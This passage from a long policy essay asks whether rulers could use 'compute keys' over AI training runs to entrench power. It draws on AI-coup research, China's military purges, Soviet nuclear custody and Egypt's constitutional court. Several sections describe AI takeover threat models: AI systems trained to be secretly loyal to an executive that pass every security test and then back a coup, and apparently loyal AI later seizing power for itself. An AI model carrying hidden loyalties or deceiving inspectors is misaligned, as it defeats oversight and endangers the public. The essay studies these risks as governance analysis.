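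The second premise needs a narrower definition of entrenchment. If everything that makes a ruler more popular counts, then building hospitals counts too, and no evidence could refute the argument. A fairer test is whether a country's rulers would be harder to remove with the key than without it. Rulers also want money and prestige, and approving a model that predicts crop yields doesn't make them much harder to overthrow.

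Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that the key serves only to keep the regime in power. A ruler who cares only about his own survival will still want to refuse a run that would let a company overthrow him, or one that might produce an AI system nobody can control. His refusal keeps him in office, but it may also protect other people.

### Ten firms and a veto

A government can use a veto to decide who runs large computing jobs by refusing the other applicants, even though the veto can't start a job. In a hypothetical country, ten firms own 10,000 chips each, and every large run needs the government's consent. Three of the firms belong to the ruler's friends, four stay out of politics, and three have annoyed him, perhaps by hiring his critics.

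In the first year, the government refuses permission to the three firms that annoyed the ruler, citing safety. They can't train new models, so their customers leave and they sell their chips to the other seven firms, which now have about 14,300 each. Two of the four neutral firms respond by putting the ruler's relatives on their boards. In the second year, the government refuses the other two neutral firms, which also sell their chips. The five remaining firms, all loyal, now own 20,000 chips each.

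After five refusals, no firm applies to do anything the ruler would dislike, so the government refuses nothing in the third year. The veto still affects what firms do, but someone who only counted refusals might miss this.

The veto has also become more like an authorizing key. The ruler still can't start a job on a firm's chips by himself, but every firm needs his consent for its next run, so it has a reason to run his jobs. He also learns from the applications who is planning a large run and why. China can already ration compute through import permits, but those don't cover individual jobs.

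This system has disadvantages for the ruler. Five protected firms may innovate less than ten competing ones, and engineers from firms that were shut down may emigrate. A ruler who wants to keep up with other countries may therefore tolerate a firm he dislikes.

### AI that answers to one person

Approving runs can entrench a ruler more than refusing them. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Developers could build AI systems that do this work and obey one person, which the report calls "singular loyalty".

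In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat from a rival replaces soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. A ruler who also writes the law could remove the conflict between the law and his orders.

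A ruler could also gain exclusive access to the most capable systems without putting any robots in the army. He could demand unrestricted use on grounds of national security, while everyone else gets a weaker version or none. The systems could then help him plan strategy, write propaganda, design weapons and break into his opponents' computers.

Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate how much work such systems could do. They cite a projection that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain, the company could run the equivalent of one million to ten billion human workers. Even the low end is a large workforce for one person to command, and a ruler with an authorizing key could put it to work on his own.

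*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security services restrain governments today. A government can't antagonize its police and soldiers too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Police and soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints.

Davidson and colleagues say these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. They think the dangers exist in autocracies as well as democracies, but they wrote their countermeasures for democracies. One countermeasure is a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. An autocrat who adopted it would be restraining himself, and he could repeal it later.

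### When allies can no longer replace the ruler

A ruler can escape his allies' control without automating everyone's work. The following calculation extends Boix and Svolik's model to automation and is not one of their results.

Suppose governing takes a share κ of 0.60 of all political power. Others then can't replace a ruler whose own share, λ, exceeds 0.40, but he still needs allies until it reaches 0.60. If AI under his control takes over a fraction *a* of everyone else's power, his share rises from λ to λ + *a*(1 − λ). The table shows how large *a* must be for him to reach each threshold.

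| Ruler's share before automation | Fraction he must take over before others can't replace him | Fraction he must take over before he needs no allies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.35 | 8% | 38% |

A ruler who starts with 0.35 becomes irreplaceable after taking over 8% of other people's power. His allies can still refuse to work. If he holds 0.50 and nobody cooperates, neither he nor anyone else can govern. Such a strike is a weaker threat than a coup because it harms the allies too and offers them no better government.

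This affects any keyholder who relies on powerful friends. A general who protects her by threatening to support a rival can no longer carry out that threat once λ passes 0.40. So the critic's first premise, that the keyholder does what the ruler wants, becomes more accurate as the ruler automates.

Allies who want a say over compute should secure it before then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that agreements to share power after AI reaches human level are feasible only if people work on them before progress accelerates. It also recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries. That would reduce the number of new clusters under autocratic control but wouldn't affect those already in China or the Gulf.

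The extension assumes that all the power AI takes from other people goes to the ruler. If a security chief or a company controls the systems instead, their share of power grows and the ruler may become easier to replace. AI could also change κ. If κ fell to 0.55, the first threshold would rise to 0.45 and the second would fall to 0.55, halving the range in which the ruler needs allies who can't replace him.

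### Facial recognition in Chinese prefectures

There is some evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government keep control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China's prefectures, the administrative level below provinces. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

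The researchers first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as economic growth, might have caused both increases, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

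They then tested whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect unrest, so comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. The researchers instead measured how much unrest rose in each place when the weather made it more likely. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought surveillance cameras, the reduction was about half.

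Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies. This makes it less likely that places with more AI were simply better governed. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard.

A year after the police bought AI, they hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The study doesn't show whether this made repression easier, but it means fewer officers on the street could refuse an order, as *Gradual Disempowerment* would predict.

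The companies that supplied the AI benefited too. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression therefore needn't harm a country's AI industry. But these companies were winning contracts, and companies that the state denied compute would probably do worse.

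The study by Beraja and colleagues gives some support to the critic's second premise by showing that an authoritarian state buys AI for political control. It doesn't show that a compute key would add to that control. Local police bought facial recognition without any government key over compute, and facial recognition doesn't need a frontier cluster. The data also predate today's AI systems, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

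*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared how states run six systems, including a Chinese policing platform and a Russian surveillance system. It found that systems directed centrally by security or military authorities often escaped formal oversight. If the same happened with compute, the computing jobs most useful for repression would be the least likely to need a keyholder's consent.

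Sania and colleagues also found features that enable authoritarian practices in the other four systems, which were in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Israel. Separation of powers therefore doesn't prevent such practices by itself. The comparison relies on public information about secretive systems and doesn't measure how much each one strengthens a government.

### Why AI may disappoint an autocrat

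*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that predicting threats leaves rulers with a dilemma. Any prediction system needs a threshold for whom to flag. A low threshold flags many harmless people, who may turn against the government, while a high one misses real threats. The article describes China as cycling between tightening and abrupt loosening.

Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are plotting against the ruler. With a low threshold, the detection system might flag 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. With a higher threshold, it might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss half the plotters. A better system could reduce both errors, which may give a ruler another reason to approve a large training run.

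*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also questions whether autocracies simply gain from AI. It argues that the effects depend on a country's institutions, civil society and how it adopts the technology.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people through punishment and loyalty, but an AI agent can't go to prison and feels no devotion to a party or nation. It can also move across borders or copy itself. If AI also replaces workers, the regime will face more discontented citizens while it struggles to control the technology. The argument is conceptual, and Veitch offers no data showing that this is already happening.

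Veitch and Davidson's team disagree most clearly about loyalty. Veitch thinks machine loyalty is only a simulation that rulers won't be able to rely on. But a robot that reliably obeyed a ruler would be more useful to him than a soldier with a conscience, even if it felt nothing. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can make such systems reliable. Davidson and colleagues don't assume they can. They also consider a coup that succeeds at first with apparently loyal AI, which later takes power for itself.

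### When the ruler's refusal protects others

A ruler who takes that possibility seriously has reasons to use a veto, including the risk that an AI company will seize power. In the case that most concerns Davidson and colleagues, a chief executive orders the company's AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the army buys robots that pass every security test but will follow the executive in a coup. A government with a veto could demand an inspection before it approves the training run, although an inspector with weaker AI than the company's might find nothing.

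A foreign government could also try to insert secret loyalties into a model. A Gulf ruler whose ministries use American models might worry about this. He can use a veto to keep a suspect model off a cluster in his country, but he can't stop anyone from running it elsewhere.

A refusal benefits everyone if it stops an AI system that nobody could control. Most people may gain little if it stops a company from replacing one autocrat with another, unless the new autocrat would have had an AI workforce that made him even harder to remove.

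Fear for his own survival doesn't always make a ruler cautious. One who expects to lose power next year may approve a dangerous training run because it is his best chance of staying. Officials who fear him may also hide the risks of a project he likes.

Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that government oversight of AI companies might make coups by those companies less likely but abuse by governments more likely. Audits for secret loyalties have the same problem, because they could expose both an executive's plot and a hidden off-switch that a well-meaning company had built to stop an abusive government. This trade-off is worse in a state where no court or legislature can restrain the government afterwards.

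### Four threats and two kinds of key

The table compares veto and authorizing keys under four threats. It assumes that the ruler has only one kind of key and controls it.

| Threat | Ruler has a veto key | Ruler has an authorizing key |
|---|---|---|
| A company plans to seize power | He can refuse its run if he learns the purpose | He can't refuse the run, but he can use AI to investigate the company |
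| The ruler wants unchecked power | He can't start the run alone, but he can press companies to do it | He can start the run alone |
| A faction, such as the security service, plans to replace him | He can refuse its run, unless the faction controls the office that holds the key | He can't refuse the run, and a faction that captures the key can start its own |
| Someone might create an AI system that nobody can control | He provides another chance to refuse | He provides another way to start |

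Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company would start a certain dangerous run and a 50% chance that the ruler would approve it. If the two judge independently and both must agree, the chance that the run goes ahead is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, half what it would be without the ruler's veto. If either can start the run alone, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

The veto helps less if the ruler relies on the company's own safety report. In the extreme case, he approves whenever the company wants to go ahead, and the risk stays at 20%. A veto also has to come in time, because stopping the cluster may achieve little once copies of the system are running elsewhere.

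A veto key is clearly the safer of the two to give a ruler, but the case of the ten firms shows that he may be able to use it to get many of the runs he wants.

### What the key adds to a power switch

A host government can already stop a cluster by cutting its electricity, so the critic's third premise depends on what a formal key adds to that power. No study seems to have measured this for AI clusters, but the incentives suggest that a key has several advantages.

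The key is faster than an order to shut down if a foreign operator would resist or delay the order. If the ruler's own company runs the site, he can phone it, and the key saves him little time. Secrecy may matter more than speed, because a refused applicant may keep quiet in the hope of getting its next run approved.

The key also gives the ruler legal cover. A tenant that loses its electricity for political reasons may be able to sue or bring a claim under an investment treaty, but its case is weaker if its contract says that every large run needs the government's consent. The ruler can present a refusal as a safety measure. If nobody can review that refusal, the procedure becomes what Sania and colleagues call a symbolic safeguard, an accountability process without meaningful enforcement.

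Foreign recognition would strengthen this cover. If chip suppliers and other governments agree to a scheme that names the host as a keyholder, they accept in advance that it may refuse jobs. They would then find it harder to object when it refuses one for political reasons. Control of the electricity grid can't give a ruler this acceptance.

All these advantages make refusals cheaper. Suppose ten tenants each pay a state-owned operator $1 million a day. Cutting the power for a day to stop one tenant costs the state $10 million in lost fees, while refusing that tenant's job costs $1 million. If stopping a critic's project for a day is worth $3 million to the ruler, he will use the key to refuse the job but will not cut the power to stop it.

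A ruler who learns that a company is about to seize power, or that an AI system is escaping control, will cut the electricity however much damage that does, so having a less damaging option hardly matters in a real emergency. The key therefore adds most to his power over minor critics and least in the cases where his refusal would protect everyone.

In an emergency, he needs to know about the dangerous run in time. A key can help because companies must describe their runs when they apply for consent. But a duty to report large runs would give him the same warning without making it easier to refuse a critic's compute job.

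## Can rival groups inside the regime guard the key?

A ruler who fears a coup has his own reasons to split a compute key. If the army, the security service and the party apparatus each hold a part, none of them can run a job on the country's largest cluster without the others. If the ruler also needs their consent, the split is a form of internal shielding, an arrangement inside the state that stops him from using the key alone.

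### Why rulers split up their guards

Political scientists call a ruler's precautions against his own forces coup-proofing. He may put relatives in charge, move officers before they build a following, have one service spy on another, or divide his troops among several commands, as the Saudi royal family did until 2017. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes how China's army pairs its commanders with political officers who check their loyalty to the party.

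These precautions respond to the "guardianship dilemma". Soldiers strong enough to defeat an uprising are also strong enough to overthrow the ruler, and 244 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2021. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can betray a ruler by doing nothing when crowds or rebels threaten him.

Coup-proofing makes armies less competent, so older theories expect rulers to relax it when they face a strong enemy outside the regime. A ruler in an AI race with another country might similarly abandon a split key because it slowed his training runs. Coup-proofing can also harm the country. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell, 2014) suggests that leaders' efforts to stay in office contributed to the continuing conflict in eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo.

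### Plotters need secrecy and rulers don't

Suppose five officials hold keys and a training run needs four signatures. The head of the security service wants to train a system for a coup. He has one key, so he must reveal his plan to three rivals. If each has a 30% chance of reporting him, the chance that none of them does is 0.7³, or about 34%. His real odds may be worse, because a rival who reports him might get his post.

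The ruler can ask for signatures openly because the officials can't report him to anyone above him. Two refusals would block his job, but the first official to refuse doesn't know whether a second will follow. Suppose she gains 5 if the job is blocked and loses 10 if she refuses alone, because the ruler will dismiss her. If she thinks the chance of a second refusal is *p*, she will refuse only if 5*p* exceeds 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds. Officials who have informed on each other for years will seldom trust each other that much.

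If all five had to sign, one refusal would be enough to block approval. But the official who refused would still face the ruler alone when he moved to replace her, because the distrust that makes it hard for rivals to plot against him also makes it hard for them to resist him together.

A rival may still refuse a job that threatens her own organization, much as a Gulf ruler's relatives might.

### Who held Soviet nuclear weapons

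Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. Soviet leaders wanted weapons that would fire on their orders and that no faction could turn against them.

In the early 1950s, the organization that built the Soviet bombs also stored them, so the air force had the aircraft but not the weapons. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, oversaw the bomb programme until his arrest in 1953. Around the end of the decade, the defence ministry took over storage and assigned it to a special directorate, separate from the units that would fire the weapons. Western analysts long believed that the KGB, the state security service, also had custody of warheads, but it is unclear how much it held and until when.

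Mounting a stored warhead on a missile takes time, which became a problem once both superpowers wanted to be able to launch within minutes. The Soviet Union then kept warheads on its missiles and divided the launch procedure instead. By the later 1980s, the party leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a portable terminal called Cheget. The terminals sent permission to the General Staff, which would then send launch orders to the missile forces. The KGB had no such terminal, but it guarded the leader and ran his secure telephone lines.

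### The terminals in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, the KGB cut the telephone lines at the house in Crimea where Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday. This also cut off his terminal. KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov and defence minister Dmitry Yazov had joined a plot to take power, and the head of Gorbachev's bodyguard service came with the delegation that confronted him.

Yazov still had his own terminal, and the plotters had Gorbachev's taken back to Moscow. The third terminal belonged to the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, Yazov's subordinate. Nothing suggests the plotters wanted to launch a missile. The commanders of the air force, the navy and the missile forces reportedly agreed to ignore any launch order. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

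The army and the KGB had watched each other for decades. But Yazov and Kryuchkov both opposed the treaty Gorbachev planned to sign on 20 August, which would have moved power from Moscow to the Soviet republics. Rival groups can guard the key against each other only while they disagree about how to use it. In 1991, the remaining safeguard was the officers who would have had to carry out an order, a role that engineers would have at a computing cluster.

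The number of signatures required would also have mattered. If the ruler and two officials hold keys to a cluster and any two can approve a job, plotters who control the officials' keys can run any job after cutting the ruler's telephone line. If all three must sign, cutting him off stops every job. A ruler who remembers 1991 would therefore want a veto for himself, whatever powers he gives to others.

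### China's warheads

China has long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, with the main site in the Qinling mountains in Shaanxi province. This protects the leadership from a rebellious missile commander, who would have few or no warheads, but it doesn't give a rival organization the means to refuse the leadership. The Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, also runs the storage sites. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and which Xi Jinping chairs. Outside analysts think China now also keeps some warheads on missiles to respond faster.

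Guarding nuclear missiles hasn't kept the Rocket Force's leaders safe. Lin and colleagues report that the party has purged all four of the force's past commanders. They attribute the purges mainly to corruption in buying equipment, but add that the force's control of the missiles brought it extra scrutiny. Whoever held the key to a frontier cluster could expect similar scrutiny.

A compute scheme could copy the Chinese arrangement for warheads by having one organization run the chips and another store a model's weights in encrypted form. This would protect models less well than warheads, because anyone who obtained the weights for one approved job might be able to keep a copy.

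### Collective leadership after Mao

A party body might be a better keyholder than an army, since China's Communist Party has tried to share power among its leaders. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping wanted to prevent another personal dictatorship. Tung and Wu (2021), in *What Can Comparative Authoritarianism Tell Us About China Under Xi Jinping*, describe the norms that followed:

- One person would be party leader, president and chairman of the Central Military Commission, for no more than two five-year terms.
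- This person would be only the "first among equals" on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making group.
- Members over 68 would leave the committee.

Only the president's term limit was a formal rule. The other limits worked as long as senior leaders expected each other to respect them.

Zeng (2018), in *Party Institutions and Authoritarian Power-Sharing*, tested whether collective leadership restrained Hu Jintao, who led the Chinese Communist Party from 2002 to 2012. Under party rules, the Politburo Standing Committee appoints provincial leaders by simple majority. The party leader calls and chairs the meeting but otherwise has the same formal influence as the other members. Zeng counted how many members of the committees that run China's 31 provincial-level regions had worked for the Communist Youth League, where Hu had built his following.

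The League's share of the two top posts in each region rose from about 8% in 2002 to 34% in 2007, then fell to 24% by 2014, after Hu had left. But his supporters did not become more likely to get posts in rich provinces, and they gained less in populous ones. Zeng calls this "constrained supremacy". Hu could reward his followers, but his colleagues apparently kept them from dominating the most valuable provinces.

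The evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the party saw the votes. We also can't use it to separate the effect of the rules from that of powerful rivals. Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, kept the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission for two years after Hu became party leader, and Tung and Wu think his influence lasted for nearly all of Hu's tenure, so Hu may have held back because he faced people he couldn't dismiss.

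Events under Xi support this second explanation. The Standing Committee still exists, but it no longer seems to restrain the leader. In March 2018, the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms. In 2022, Xi began a third term as party leader, with a Standing Committee whose members observers generally regard as his allies.

### The purge of the Central Military Commission

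In 2022, the Central Military Commission consisted of Xi and six generals. Four years later, only one of the generals was left.

| General | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Lost his posts in 2023 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in 2024, removed in 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled from the party in 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Expelled from the party in 2026 |
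| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Expelled from the party in 2026 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Became vice-chairman in 2025 and joined the Politburo in 2026 |

Zhang Youxia seemed the safest of them, because his family had long been close to Xi's. On 24 January 2026, state media announced that he and Liu Zhenli were under investigation, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). The legislature removed them from their state posts on 28 August, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026). They were expelled from the party and the army on 21 September, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline* (2026).

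The army's newspaper said the two generals had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman. If this is true, they may have resisted him for a while, but outsiders can't check it. The accusation does show what a general might face if he refused Xi's signature on a computing job.

The surviving general, Zhang Shengmin, had led the investigations of other officers. The party promoted him in October 2026 but named nobody to fill the commission's empty seats, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026).

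By February 2026, Lin and colleagues had counted 36 senior officers whom the party had officially purged since 2022, and 65 more who were missing or might have been purged. Twenty-nine of the 35 officers Xi had promoted to the highest rank since 2020 were among the confirmed or possible cases. Rulers and their appointees apparently can't rely on each other.

The purge probably slowed China's military responses. In 2024, China began large exercises around Taiwan three or four days after events it objected to. In 2025, it took 19 days in one case and 12 in another, and Lin and colleagues think the missing commanders were a likely reason. But acting officers filled many of the vacancies, and routine operations continued. If removing most of the high command mainly caused delays of a few weeks, the prospect of a delayed training run wouldn't protect a keyholder from removal.

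### What a key held by a party body would mean

If the seven-member Standing Committee held a key and decided by majority, four members would have to approve a job. Under Hu, the committee might have refused a job that threatened Jiang's allies. Under Xi, he would probably control the committee's key, because most or all of the members share his aims or depend on him.

A key held by the Central Military Commission would offer even less protection. The constitution makes the chairman responsible for the commission's work, so the generals can't outvote him. Giving the party and the state separate keys would not help either. ThePrint notes that each has its own Central Military Commission, but the two normally have the same members.

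The purge also shows that a scheme needs a rule for vacancies. If the law required the consent of four of the commission's seven members, no job could run with only two members left, and Xi would have to appoint new members or change the law. If the law instead required a majority of the sitting members, both would have to agree, so removing the others would have given Zhang Shengmin a veto. Xi could remove that veto by appointing two loyal officers.

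Zhang Youxia kept his state post for seven months after the investigation began. If he had been the keyholder, he might have kept that legal role without being free to sign or refuse. If the law had let a deputy sign for him, Xi could have chosen the deputy.

The party may be reviving some of the older language. *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, a Japanese commentary reposted by HeadTopics, reports that in a decision of 1 November 2026 the party stressed collective leadership and said that no individual may stand above the organization. The commentary suggests that Xi may be making a concession before he seeks a fourth term in 2027. But according to ABC Color, the October meeting also approved a directive on party discipline that stressed obedience to the leadership's orders. A statement supporting collective leadership would restrain Xi only if other leaders could safely use it against him.

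### Comrades from the same war

Some authoritarian rulers share power with their generals for decades. *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* (Meng and Paine, 2022) studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by victorious rebels had fewer coups and seldom broke down. Angola's ruling party, in power since 1975, and Rwanda's, in power since 1994, both began this way. More than three-quarters of the rebel regimes that took power after independence were still governing when Meng and Paine wrote.

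They explain this by what happens during the fighting. A rebel leader must delegate to his commanders to win battles, so over many years they learn whether they can trust each other. After victory, the rebels replace the old army with their own. The leader can then appoint a comrade as defence minister, and rebel regimes do so more often than other authoritarian regimes. Rulers elsewhere often keep the post themselves or leave it empty because they fear what a minister with troops might do.

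The comparison doesn't prove that power-sharing caused the stability. Rebels who win a long war may also last because they have destroyed their opponents.

If the theory holds, a defence minister who fought beside the ruler could be a more independent keyholder than a judge or regulator. But a ruler can't create such trust by decree when he builds a data centre, and it may disappear with the generation that fought. China's Communist Party won power in a civil war in 1949. Zhang Youxia and Xi are both sons of men who fought for it, but their fathers' friendship didn't protect Zhang.

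### A stronger guardian is a stronger rival

Rulers without this history have to consider how a powerful guardian might use his power. Paine (2020) notes in *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* that bringing a rival into central government can give him the means to strike quickly in a coup. In Chad, for example, three warring parties divided the top posts between them in 1979. The defence minister later used his troops to attack the government and won in 1982.

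*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) models this danger mathematically. Sharing power makes the ruler's promises more believable, but it also improves the other side's chances in a revolt. A simplified example, not taken from the model, shows why the ruler may refuse to share power even if refusing leads to a fight.

Suppose control of the state is worth 100 and a fight would destroy 20 of that. A rival doesn't trust promises of money, so he will revolt unless the ruler gives him a share of power. He has a 30% chance of winning. If they fight, the ruler can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 and the rival 0.3 × 80 = 24.

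If sharing power raises the rival's chance of winning to 60%, the rival can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from a later revolt, so he will demand at least 48 to remain peaceful. That leaves the ruler with at most 52, so he prefers to fight now for 56. Both would be better off if the rival took 35 and never used his new strength, but the rival can't credibly promise this. With these numbers, the ruler shares power only if the rival's chance of winning would stay below 55% afterward.

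Paine also finds that the extra strength can help keep the peace, because it lets the rival defend the concession he has received. The rival must be strong enough to deter the ruler from taking the concession back, but not so strong that the ruler would rather fight than grant it.

### Does a compute key give its holder any force?

A veto over training runs gives its holder almost no protection from the police, because the compute key works only through the cluster. A general, by contrast, has troops who can fight without anyone else's approval.

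A veto over running finished models could be more powerful. If the police relied on a cluster for surveillance, or the army relied on it to control its drones, the keyholder could switch these systems off during an uprising. This would be the kind of betrayal by inaction that Paine describes.

The strength of a keyholder's threat to refuse to sign depends on how long the ruler needs to bypass the key. The Soviet coup of 1991 was over in three days, so if the ruler needed a week to move his systems to another cluster, her refusal might decide who won. It would hardly matter if he had a backup that started within an hour. She would also need licences that expire quickly, so that she could stop jobs already running.

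An authorizing key would let her run jobs against the ruler, though she would still need soldiers or armed robots to hold the capital.

In the numerical example, the ruler would accept a veto over training that raised a rival's chance of winning from 30% to 31%, but that veto would do little to protect her. He would reject a veto over the police systems that raised her chance to 60%. A key that raised her chance to 50% might be acceptable to him and still give her some protection. But once he had agreed, he could make her key less useful by building a backup cluster and keeping the backup's key for himself.

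## Can courts or special legal zones protect the key?

A ruler may leave a court alone because investors want it, even if nobody in the country would fight for its judges. Companies hesitate to build where the government can seize their property, and they don't trust such a government's promises. The government can gain their trust by creating a court that can rule against it and then obeying the rulings. If a court like this held a compute key, the risk of losing investors' money would deter the ruler from overruling it.

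### What overruling a court costs

Suppose ignoring a ruling is worth *G* to the ruler. There is a probability *p* that investors learn of the violation and stop trusting the court, in which case he loses investment worth *L* to him. He obeys as long as *G* is less than *p* × *L*.

Suppose *L* is $5 billion and a court orders a state company to pay a foreign tenant $200 million for taking the tenant's chips. Every investor follows the case, so *p* is 0.9. Ignoring the ruling would cost the ruler $4.5 billion on average, so he makes the company pay.

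The same court then blocks a secret training run for the security service. Few investors hear about it, and those who do may not see a threat to their own property, so *p* is only 0.1. The ruler overrules the court if the run is worth more than $500 million to him. The bargain can therefore hold in commercial disputes and fail in political ones.

The bargain also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. The economist Mancur Olson argued that secure autocrats protect property because they expect to tax it for years, while insecure ones are more tempted to take what they can now. A ruler who wants a training run because he fears a coup will therefore care least about investors when the court most needs their support.

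### Egypt's constitutional court

Gamal Abdel Nasser's government nationalized almost all of Egypt's private sector, and in 1969 he dismissed more than 200 judges and other judicial officials. Moustafa (2003), in *Law versus the State*, describes how Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, tried to win investors back. Sadat promised to respect private property in a 1971 law, a new constitution that year and a 1974 investment law. The official result of the vote on the constitution, 99.98% in favor, can't have convinced investors that the government followed its own rules.

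Foreign direct investment in Egypt totaled only about $442 million from 1971 to 1980. Most investment, foreign and Egyptian combined, went into services, tourism and other non-industrial businesses, where investors risked less than in factories. Nearly every American firm that came bought insurance against expropriation and similar risks.

In 1979, Sadat created the Supreme Constitutional Court, which could strike down laws. Mustafa Khalil, then prime minister, told Moustafa that the ruling party could use its majority to change any law, and that Sadat had this problem in mind when he created the court. Another official who worked on the reform also mentioned pressure from Egyptian lawyers but considered pressure from foreign investors and embassies more important. Both men spoke about twenty years later, though the timing supports their accounts. Eight earlier drafts had each left the government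 some direct control over the court, for example through renewable terms for judges.

The 1979 law protected the judges much better. The president couldn't dismiss them, and only the court itself could discipline them. The court managed its own budget, and its members couldn't accept the well-paid consulting jobs that ministries used to reward cooperative judges elsewhere. The president chose new members from two nominations, one by the chief justice and one by the court's general assembly, but in practice both always named the same person. The president could choose the chief justice freely, but for two decades always appointed the court's most senior member.

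### Why the government put up with it

The court soon did what Sadat wanted. Thousands of Egyptians received compensation for property the state had taken. But the government's opponents could use the court too. Its rulings against the election laws in 1987 and 1990 forced early parliamentary elections, and in 1988 it made the government legalize an opposition party. In June 2000, it struck down a law that restricted civil associations, and weeks later it ruled that judges must supervise every polling station.

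Moustafa gives several reasons why the government tolerated this for so long. One is that the court's economic rulings removed socialist-era laws that the government wanted to abolish without taking the blame. In 1997, for instance, the court ended tenants' rights to exchange apartments or pass on their leases, and ministers could say they were only obeying the constitution.

The judges also avoided challenging the government's most important powers. They upheld the emergency security courts and put off ruling on whether the president could send civilians to military courts. Moustafa calls this "insulated liberalism". The unresolved cases gave the judges some leverage. According to sources Moustafa considers credible, they privately warned the government that they would decide such cases against it if it attacked their independence.

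Even when the government obeyed the rulings, it found ways around them. In the 2000 election, judges prevented fraud inside the polling stations, so the police kept voters from reaching the stations, in some places by blocking roads two or three kilometres away. A court with a compute key could face the same problem if it supervised one cluster while the security service used another.

### How Mubarak took the court back

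By the late 1990s, economic reform had slowed and the government needed the court less, while human rights groups were bringing dozens of cases to it each year. In July 1998, President Hosni Mubarak issued a decree limiting the compensation that taxpayers could claim after a ruling. The justice minister estimated that losing the pending sales tax cases could cost the state up to 7.7 billion pounds ($2.3 billion).

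*Supreme Constitutional Court of Egypt*, a critical response to Moustafa's work, puts more weight on this threat to the government's revenue. If it is right, a ruler may tolerate a court's commercial rulings only while they cost the government little.

When the chief justice retired in late 2001, Mubarak replaced him with Fathi Naguib, the second most powerful official in the justice ministry. Naguib had drafted the law on associations that the court had struck down the year before. He announced that he would recruit five more judges, increasing the court's size by half. Neither step broke the law, because the president could appoint a chief justice from outside and no rule fixed the number of judges.

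Moustafa wrote too soon afterwards to measure the effect on rulings. EIPSS's *Egypt's Constitutional Court*, an openly partisan account, says that after the 2011 uprising the court sided with the military and helped it end Egypt's democratic experiment.

The court had kept its independence for about 22 years, which suggests that the need for investment can protect judges for a long time, even when they embarrass the ruler. But Mubarak needed only one retirement to start taking control, and investors had little reason to object to a new chief justice as long as their property was safe.

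The court could have held the key safely only if the law had closed both of these gaps, and even then Mubarak might have used the military courts. A ruler who wanted a particular training run could similarly leave the court intact and bypass it by declaring the run a military matter.

### Where Chinese courts became fairer, and for whom

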